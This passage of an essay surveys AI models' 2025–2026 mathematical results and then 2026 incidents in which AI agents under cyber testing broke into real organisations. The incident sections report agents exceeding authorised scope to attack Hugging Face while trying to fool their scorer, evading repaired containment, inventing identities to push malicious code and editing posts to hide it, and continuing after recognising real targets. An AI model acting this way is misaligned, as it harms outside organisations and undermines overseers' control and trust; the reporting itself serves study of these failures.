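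The model's written working also resembles conjecture and criticism more closely than FunSearch does. Arul Shankar, who read it, reported that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, trying ideas from many areas of mathematics and quickly dropping them. He said it became methodical once it reached the idea that worked. He concluded that such models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas", not just of helping mathematicians.

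### How large a leap it was

Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. A proof would apparently have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

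He then suggested a way to measure the size of a leap. Imagine giving an expert hints until they can work out the rest of a proof alone. If the hints take up k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t,

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible sequences. Surprising hints should count for more than their length suggests. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use number systems of increasing degree. Gowers thought the whole sequence fairly short. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related problem of Erdős would need a much longer one, because it brought in several ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

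Another group's experiment fits this assessment. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working through 15 rounds with no internet access, produced a 22-page draft built around the same central idea. If so, more than one model could reach the idea. But the experimenters already knew that the conjecture was false, and for this problem even a hint to look for a counterexample would help a lot.

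In Boden's terms, the proof is combinational, because it applied number theory to a geometry problem that most specialists approached in other ways. It is also exploratory, because it revealed an overlooked possibility within the accepted rules of mathematics. It did not change Erdős's question or the standard for answering it, so it was not transformational or a conceptual leap.

The proof does refute the claim that machines cannot produce new results. Bringsjord had challenged anyone who thought mathematical discovery was algorithmic to produce an algorithm that contributes meaningfully alongside people. Gowers said he would have recommended this proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Bringsjord could still hold that people can do something no algorithm can, but he would need a different example.

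Bloom and Tsimerman attribute the model's success largely to patience, knowledge of many techniques, and trying approaches that a person would dismiss. These strengths matter for AI risk because they would also help a machine find flaws in software.

### Two problems out of 68

Wood also warned that one success doesn't show how often models claim a proof and are wrong. Epoch AI tried to measure the success rate in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), using 68 unsolved problems that Bloom chose because he considered them both difficult and significant. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had an offline library of papers but no internet access. An attempt counted only if the model wrote a proof or disproof in Lean and a separate program accepted it.

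GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, disproving one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then let Astra make more attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. In total, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, at a cost of over $220,000. It solved one of them in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved two others in only one of three attempts each. A further 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

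Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. OpenAI's unit distance proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore have found a proof that it couldn't formalise within the budget. Even so, the low score is a useful corrective to announcements in which the companies report successes and say little about the attempts behind them.

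The figure was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and machines had between them solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a large set of papers that OpenAI released that month.

### Navier–Stokes

A month before that release, OpenAI claimed a much more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Written so as to give the outside force F, for a fluid of constant density, they are

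F = ∂V/∂t + (V·∇)V + ∇P − ν∇²V,

where V is the fluid's velocity at each point, P is its pressure and ν measures its viscosity, or internal friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, each with a prize of $1 million.

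OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and blows up under a smooth force. Smoothness matters because anyone can write down a motion that blows up and use the Navier–Stokes equation to calculate the force behind it, but that force would normally become infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up, and the terms that add up to the force become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, so the result answers the problem as written, but it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an external force.

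People did more here than in the unit distance case. OpenAI's researchers started the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and when one group solved a related question about fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from other problems to this one. They also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working in it, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and stressed that mathematicians and models had produced it together.

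The strategy came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) explains that they had shown how to stack infinitely many layers of well-behaved fluid motion so that the whole blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth. The article reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on this work, and that the agents' contribution was to make the combined force smooth. On that account, the proof is exploratory, because it completed an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had opened up.

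Who took the last step first is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI models on closely related problems. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their method and that its researchers then used a model to finish the work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. It conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. The dispute makes it harder to tell how much of the idea came from the model.

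Outside checks have mostly supported the mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the proof in the paper. But Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, build on OpenAI's solution to construct a blowup near any given smooth motion.

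### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, published the results it considered significant. The release contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. The claims listed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. A panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

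About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had ruined the argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

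The errors found so far affect a small part of the release, but this is weak evidence about the rest, because checking hundreds of papers takes time and some are barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

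The manuscripts also bear on whether a machine can choose its own problems. People had posed the unit distance and Navier–Stokes problems long before. But several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions that the 722 manuscripts answer. These questions were very specific, or their answers went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this.

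If they are right, the model can find questions worth answering in an existing field, and the claim that machines never choose their own problems is false in a modest sense. That would not be enough to show good judgement about which problems matter, because a model could generate many questions and keep those it could answer, and OpenAI's staff still decided which results were worth publishing. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. A full list showing who or what posed each problem would help to settle the matter.

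### Proofs that nobody understands

Until recently, the only way to check a proof was to follow it, so a convincing proof usually taught its readers why the result was true. Software such as Lean can check a proof that no one has followed. In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is half of another Millennium problem. The theory is the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version matched the problem and said in November that they were satisfied. They also wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the model's own 1,147-page proof.

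This proof also continues a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He believes there is no earlier work to build on for the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved the mass gap soon, that would be better evidence of a conceptual leap than anything so far.

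On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he says he chose the approach himself and Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, which he does not yet fully understand. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

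Reports differ on how far outsiders have checked the proof. That article states that nobody outside Alpöge's side had yet reported confirming that the Lean statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, but a numerical certificate on which that proof depends had not yet been released.

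For Deutsch, the important question is whether such a proof contains an explanation, which can't be determined from a certificate of correctness. Bloom similarly asked whether the unit distance proof had taught us anything about discrete geometry, and answered with a "moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory matters more to such questions than anyone had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. The link to number theory is an explanation, and people could extract it because the argument fits on a few pages. We won't know whether the longer proofs contain new ideas or only very long calculations until someone understands them.

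Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished machine learning research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the researchers may have been strict judges of work on their own questions. But the outcome fits the fall in ratings when people carried out research ideas that a language model had proposed in 2024. Models seem to do better when a computer can check their work than when they have to judge what is worth reporting.

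### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a more direct test of conceptual leaps. Developers would train a model only on what physicists wrote before Einstein's theory of relativity and see whether it arrived at the theory. Relativity is a clear example of a leap because it changed what physicists meant by time and simultaneity. A model that had never read about the theory could not be retrieving it.

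Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a model called Ranke-4B from scratch on text from before 1913. They built it to help scholars study how people thought at the time, and it has only about 4 billion weights, so its failure to find Einstein's next theory, general relativity, would be little evidence about what a frontier model could do. A larger version would run short of training text, because far less survives from before 1913 than developers now use. A success would need careful checking, since a misdated book or a modern preface in the training text could reveal the answer, as could a leading question from someone who knows what Einstein found.

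Epoch AI's benchmark is a version of this test over a much shorter period. None of the models it had evaluated by late October had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, when all 68 problems were still unsolved. Astra's solutions were therefore new to it. But they prove or disprove statements that people had already written down, and the rules of mathematics determine what counts as success.

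Deutsch's claim is about new explanatory theories, and none of the results from 2025 and 2026 is a clear example of one. The results therefore don't refute his claim, but anyone who defends it now has to accept that programs can disprove a conjecture most experts had believed for eighty years.

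## 2026: harm done by AI agents whose understanding is disputed

In the summer of 2026, agents built on models similar to those that had found new proofs broke into the computers of real organisations. The break-ins tested Searle's 2014 claim that there is no danger of machines without real motives turning on people by themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet.

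Many of the agents found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI later opened the records to three outside researchers, two of them from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to one of its computer clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

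The instructions allowed each agent to use only the flaw named in its task, and many agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

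### What the agents were after

Some of the tasks had no solution because the named flaw could not lead to the flag. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained them. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to find clues to how the scorer worked.

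Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

These figures are rough, because the investigators did not check the classifications in detail and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. The investigators found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. But some of the behaviour suggests the same conclusion. One agent that directed hundreds of others hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. When the agents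 it had sent found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. An agent that wanted to do damage, or to control computers for its own sake, would have had no reason to stop there.

A system has a goal in a functional sense if it adjusts its actions to circumstances in ways that keep leading towards the same result. The agents had goals by this standard, because they divided up the work, dropped methods that failed and tried others, all to get a passing score. In 2014 Hibbard warned of machines that would tamper with the source of their approval, and agents that research how to trick their own scorer come close to this.

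The incident supports only half of the usual argument about intermediate goals, which is that a capable system will gather resources and try to stay in operation. The agents collected credentials and computers that might prove useful. But self-preservation was evidently not necessary for a large and persistent attack. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own run, because the results might help the others. One that thought it had already spoiled its chances reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

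### How training can produce a persistent goal

OpenAI traced much of this behaviour to training. Reinforcement learning makes the steps of a rewarded attempt more likely, as it does when developers train reasoning models. In the simplest textbook version, each attempt changes the model's weights θ by

Δθ = η R ∇ log π(a₁, …, a_T),

where R is the reward, a₁ to a_T are the steps of the attempt, π is the probability the model gave to that sequence of steps, and η sets the size of the change. The formula contains no term for whether the steps were the ones the designers had in mind.

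In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a program it could test but not see. It got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no function for this. The agent explored its surroundings, took control of parts of the system it was not meant to touch, set the time there and was also rewarded. When a task has no legitimate solution, only illegitimate attempts can earn a reward, so training on it reinforces only those. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

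OpenAI had also trained this model, an internal one it did not intend to release, to keep working for a long time without giving up. During the test, agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the others on the message board. Training had also rewarded agents for working together through an official tool, and OpenAI thinks this habit carried over to channels it had not provided.

This explanation does not depend on whether the model desires anything. Searle would say that training has produced a machine that behaves as if it wanted a passing score. Many functionalist philosophers, who define mental states by what they do, would say that an internal state that guides behaviour like this is a desire, or something like one. Both should expect the model to look for a workaround the next time it is given an impossible task.

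### Anthropic's and AISI's disclosures

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the internet available.

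The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 concluded despite these signs that its targets were simulated, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal test model broke into a third organisation, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

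The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in its own test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

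Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI considers the deception a by-product of the agent's pursuit of its task.

### Real motives and observer-relative ones

On Searle's account, an agent "wanted" to know how the scorer worked only in an observer-relative sense, because people who read its output interpret it that way. His account also implies that nothing inside the computer wanted anything, and that the agent in AISI's test was not really lying when it used false names.

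If he was right, one can describe the events without mental words. A network computed a series of tokens, some of which were commands. Software ran the commands, and copies of private files left Hugging Face's computers. This description covers everything the company's engineers had to repair. Similarly, the maintainer in AISI's case had to notice that the code was dangerous, whether or not a liar was behind the accounts.

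Whether an AI agent has real motives would matter more to how dangerous it is if those motives changed its behaviour, perhaps by making it pursue a goal for longer or in a wider range of situations. But people could then observe that behaviour and assess the danger from it. Agents that behave the same way do the same harm, whether or not their motives are real. Real desires could still matter a great deal to whether the agents deserve blame, or whether deleting them could wrong them.

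Searle's narrower conclusion, that no computer will destroy us out of malice, survives, since investigators found no malice. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agent still broke into a company's systems, and the incidents are counterexamples to the further premise Searle needed, that a machine will not do serious harm on its own unless it has a real motive.

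### Faulty tools or something else

A critic can accept all these facts and still think they show little. People built the tests, told the agents to attack computers and switched off the safeguards. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, and Anthropic told its models something false. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that AISI's agents had received no explicit instructions about what was forbidden online. People also failed to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. According to OpenAI's own account, staff who traced suspicious activity to the test on 27 June advised that there was no need to stop it. The damage was limited. On this view, the agents resemble a badly adjusted machine that injures a bystander, and it is a mistake to talk of rebellion.

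Anthropic's case fits this reading best. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). It has an interest in this conclusion, but the false prompt explains much of what happened. The prompt explains less about Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the company was real.

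OpenAI's case fits the comparison with a faulty brake less well. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged it as much a failure of alignment as of security. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. It closed the weakness they had used and wiped the messages they had left there. Within days of the tests restarting, agents had found a new way to communicate and another way out. Because they got around the repairs by new routes, a list of known faults would have been a poor guide to what they would do next.

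The impossible tasks don't fully explain this behaviour either, because AISI's agents sometimes exceeded their limits even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 other incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. Outsiders then read the records and published an account unflattering to OpenAI. Both facts count against a publicity stunt, which some commentators suspected, according to Pinsent Masons.

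The critics have a good point about the test conditions. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. This suggests that ordinary users face much less risk than the tests might imply. It also means that safety depended on those instructions, which people can change or leave out.

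The basic argument for AI risk never required AI to rebel. It assumes that people set the AI's task, so the fact that they did is not an objection to it.

### When poor understanding adds to the danger

The incidents suggest that a machine can misunderstand its situation and still be competent enough to do harm, and that the misunderstanding can make the harm worse. This counts against the objection from understanding, which assumes that a machine that misunderstands the world will be too incompetent to do much harm.

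OpenAI's agents were wrong about the scorer and attacked Hugging Face to solve a problem that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted the flags they had calculated and received full marks. Without this mistake, they would still have cheated, but they probably would not have attacked Hugging Face.

Mythos 5 made a different mistake by deciding that its environment was a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. Early in its run, it had noted that if the internet were real, publishing the software would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". When automated scanners at a real security company installed the software, it treated them as part of the exercise. The model understood software well enough to attack real systems, but it thought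 this was harmless because it mistook them for part of a simulation.

Agents also misjudged how to supervise one another. They customarily announced a risky plan and waited for objections. One agent waited about 40 seconds, received no reply and went ahead.

Brooks's Roomba had no concept of people, which hardly mattered because a small vacuum cleaner can do them little harm. A similar gap is much more dangerous in a system with access to the internet and the skill to use it. Brooks was right that such gaps in competence are common, but they are a reason for more caution when the system can also act.

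More accurate beliefs prevent harm only if the system is also disposed to act on them in the right way. A model that understands its situation may still carry on, as Opus 4.7 did, and as did the many agents that knew Hugging Face was out of bounds. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it worked out the truth, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. Ignorance can also limit harm, since an agent that judged people better might have got the malicious code past the maintainer.

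### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The agents could break into a company without anyone first establishing that they were conscious or had real motives, so the objection from conscious understanding does not rule out harm on this scale. The agents also found unknown weaknesses, tested their ideas and corrected their mistakes, which refutes the claim that machines lack functional understanding of computer systems. Deutsch's reassurance is weakened too, because the agents repeatedly got past obstacles that people had put there to stop them, whether or not they created any explanations in his sense.

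A catastrophe would require much more. These agents were trying to get a test score, and investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people, as opposed to automatic checks. Agents occasionally held back on ethical grounds. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have meant manipulating a real person. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents waited or told the others that their credentials no longer worked. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

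The limited damage is not strong evidence that people could contain a more dangerous group of agents. Early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face shut the attackers out, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all those the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until eight days later.

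## 2023 to 2026: how the critics and their opponents restated their positions

In 2014, Brooks called AI a tool and not a threat. Six months before OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, he predicted that developers would have to box language models in. Bringsjord, Deutsch, the philosophers who follow Searle, and the people who worry about AI risk have also restated their views. A critic's new claim can be more accurate than the old one but less reassuring.

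### Brooks: tools that need a box

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) gives his yearly review of the forecasts he published on 1 January 2018. He gives himself partial credit for language models. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper was already in print. Language models fit this, because the paper that introduced their basic design came out in June 2017, but he admits he did not foresee that they would be the next big thing.

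He now holds that a language model gives "something that sounds like an answer" rather than answering a question directly. On his account, models have learned which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world. He first used ChatGPT while adapting a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular machine, to Apple's M1 chips. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions on which functions in Apple's software to use, with names that looked just like real ones. The functions didn't exist, which ChatGPT acknowledged when he asked for the documentation.

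This is a weaker claim than his 2017 one that the image labellers of the day couldn't answer questions about a Frisbee at all. His explanation also infers too much about what a model has learned from how developers train it. Claude used a representation of a spider to get from webs to eight legs, and a proof that Lean has accepted is logically valid as well as sounding like a proof.

Brooks predicts that in the decade to the end of 2035, developers will build mechanisms around language models to box them in, and that the arms races will be about those mechanisms. He says nobody has yet invented them for most applications. He thinks boxing in a model improves it, which more training doesn't necessarily do. His best example is coding assistants, which he thinks made real progress in 2025 in an important but narrow field.

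In 2014 Brooks thought AI was harmless because it understood so little, but in 2026 he gives poor understanding as his reason for not deploying a model without containment. He was probably thinking of invented legal citations rather than a catastrophe, though "dangerous" is one of the words he uses for a bad deployment. But the more a model can do, the more safety depends on containing it, and in July agents found new ways to escape containment that OpenAI had just repaired. Brooks now proposes managing the danger with technology that he says mostly doesn't exist yet, which gives no reason to think the danger is small.

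His longer-term forecasts are safer. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and that none would understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050. Both forecasts concern robots, so nothing language models have done so far settles either one. They also offer little reassurance about AI risk, because AI agents can do harm without a body, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

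### Bringsjord: from impossible machines to dangerous assistants

In October 2023 Bringsjord spoke at an event run by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. The slides, by Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2023), in *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive “Reasoning” from LLMs*, contain this argument:

1. Today's language models can't reason validly.
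2. Intelligence analysis requires valid reasoning.
3. So language models can't be good intelligence analysts, and they are dangerous assistants to human ones.

Like the original objections, the argument starts from an ability that machines lack, but it ends in a warning. The slides add that an adversary could use language models to produce persuasive but invalid arguments for something false. They also advertise the speakers' patented logic software as the remedy. The speakers therefore had a commercial interest in the problem, though the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

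*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both dangers. Galactica, a language model meant to help scientists, wrote whole papers with invented references. The Lying Machine, which Micah Clark built in 2010, was a logic program designed to persuade. It kept separate records of its own beliefs and those it attributed to its audience. Using a psychological theory of how people reason badly, it then chose arguments that the audience would find convincing, whether or not they were valid. In experiments, people found its fallacious arguments credible even when they also saw sound rebuttals.

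In Bringsjord's own view, the Lying Machine understood nothing, but it still changed what people believed. The paper concludes that AI that doesn't use proofs and explicit arguments leaves "room for plenty of rational concern". His argument against superintelligence may still hold, but he no longer treats the lack of understanding as a reason not to worry about the machines people actually use.

Bringsjord has been less willing to revise his predictions. Pat Flynn interviewed him for a series that included Mind Matters' *Consciousness Conundrum* (2024) and that Intelligent Design the Future rebroadcast in *What Separates AI From the Qualities of the Human Mind* (2026). When Flynn asked which predictions had failed, Bringsjord said he didn't think any had. But his December 2022 prediction that no machine could write a decent short story on the spot had looked wrong within a year.

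The predictions Bringsjord discussed with Flynn came from his 1992 book, *What Robots Can and Can't Be*. He had predicted that machines would eventually pass for people over a limited period. He thought this was beginning to happen, but said an expert judge could still unmask a chatbot in a few minutes. He had also predicted that AI would fail at systematic reasoning about the infinite. A third prediction concerned beliefs about beliefs, such as "Austin believes that Selmer believes that Pat is talking to Selmer", which readers of detective novels follow easily. His colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu had just tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Bringsjord reported that it couldn't plan how to change another agent's mind if the plan involved nested beliefs of this kind.

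By the end of 2026 the second and third predictions looked much weaker. OpenAI's agents completed a construction that stacks infinitely many layers of fluid motion. They handled only finite strings of symbols, which Bringsjord could raise as an objection, but it would apply equally to human mathematicians. In AISI's test, the agent that posed as several people was evidently trying to make a software maintainer believe that other people believed its code was sound. The maintainer wasn't persuaded, but Bringsjord had said that the machine couldn't form such a layered plan at all.

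His confidence rests on an argument by the philosopher James Ross that formal thinking can't be a physical process, because formal thinking is determinate and physical processes aren't. Someone who adds is definitely adding, but everything an adding machine has ever done also fits some other rule, such as one that agrees with addition up to a huge number and then always gives 5. Flynn accepted the argument but asked whether it predicts anything about what machines will be able to do. Bringsjord replied that, on this argument, rigorous, checkable reasoning should remain extremely hard throughout this century for any AI not built on formal logic.

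That prediction doesn't follow, because if Ross is right, a pocket calculator isn't really adding either, yet it still gets the sums right. Bringsjord argues similarly from Searle, who he says is completely right that such machines understand nothing. He takes their failures to confirm an "implicit prediction" of Searle's, but Searle assumed that the Chinese room's answers were perfect. Bringsjord added the prediction of failure himself, and that is the part the mathematics of 2026 contradicts.

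A fuller statement of his case may be coming. Rapaport's draft *Will AI Succeed?* is one half of a proposed debate book in which Bringsjord will argue the "No" side.

Other critics have kept the objection from originality almost unchanged. An essay that Mind Matters (2025) reprinted in May 2025 compares language models equipped with web search to the Library of Congress. It argues that both hold a great deal of knowledge, but neither understands anything or can generate original insights. Most of the parts of the unit distance proof were already in the literature, but a model put them together a year later, which a library doesn't do by itself.

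### Searle's argument after his death

Searle died in September 2025, aged 93. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has since become one of the best-known defenders of a similar position. In a 2025 paper he used Searle's term "biological naturalism" for the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. He thinks current kinds of AI are unlikely to become conscious. But he separates consciousness from intelligence, so in his view a machine could keep becoming more capable without ever having an experience. Floridi, who had compared computers to toasters in his reply to Searle, described language models as "agency without intelligence" in the title of a 2023 paper.

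These versions are more defensible than Searle's 2014 review because they keep the part of his view that experiments haven't undermined and drop his conclusion that machines are therefore safe. As a result, they give no reassurance about what machines might do.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questions even the part they keep, arguing in *AI and Consciousness* that consciousness in near-term AI might be impossible but isn't obviously so. Part of his evidence is sociological. Global workspace theory is probably the leading scientific account of consciousness, and its leading advocate, Dehaene, was already writing about conscious machines in 2017. Schwitzgebel thinks nobody, including the experts, knows whether machines will be conscious, and that society won't find out.

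Searle's argument needs the premise that computers aren't conscious, so if that premise is uncertain, any reassurance that rests on it is uncertain too. Schwitzgebel also describes a danger that arises only if Searle was right. People who mistakenly believed that AIs had inner lives might put "sham" AI lovers and children ahead of human ones and take the AIs' advice about where society should go.

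### Deutsch and the quantum gravity test

On 24 September 2025 Deutsch accepted a test for artificial general intelligence, after long refusing to offer one. According to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, this came about while Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was on stage in Berlin with the publisher Mathias Döpfner. Altman named Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book, and Döpfner then surprised him by putting Deutsch on screen, live from Oxford.

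Deutsch doesn't think language models lead to general intelligence. Altman asked him to suppose that a future GPT-8 really did work out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did so, including what problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on this one. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if...* quotes the conditions Altman set.

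The story matters as much to Deutsch as the solution. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". A system that turns a prompt into an output has had its motivation chosen for it. He thinks science begins when someone sees a problem, and the guesses and criticism come afterwards.

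This is consistent with what he wrote in 2012 and 2019. He had always said that people create their own objectives, and quantum gravity has no known answers against which a developer could train a program. Accepting a particular achievement in advance also made his view easier to prove wrong, which counts in its favour.

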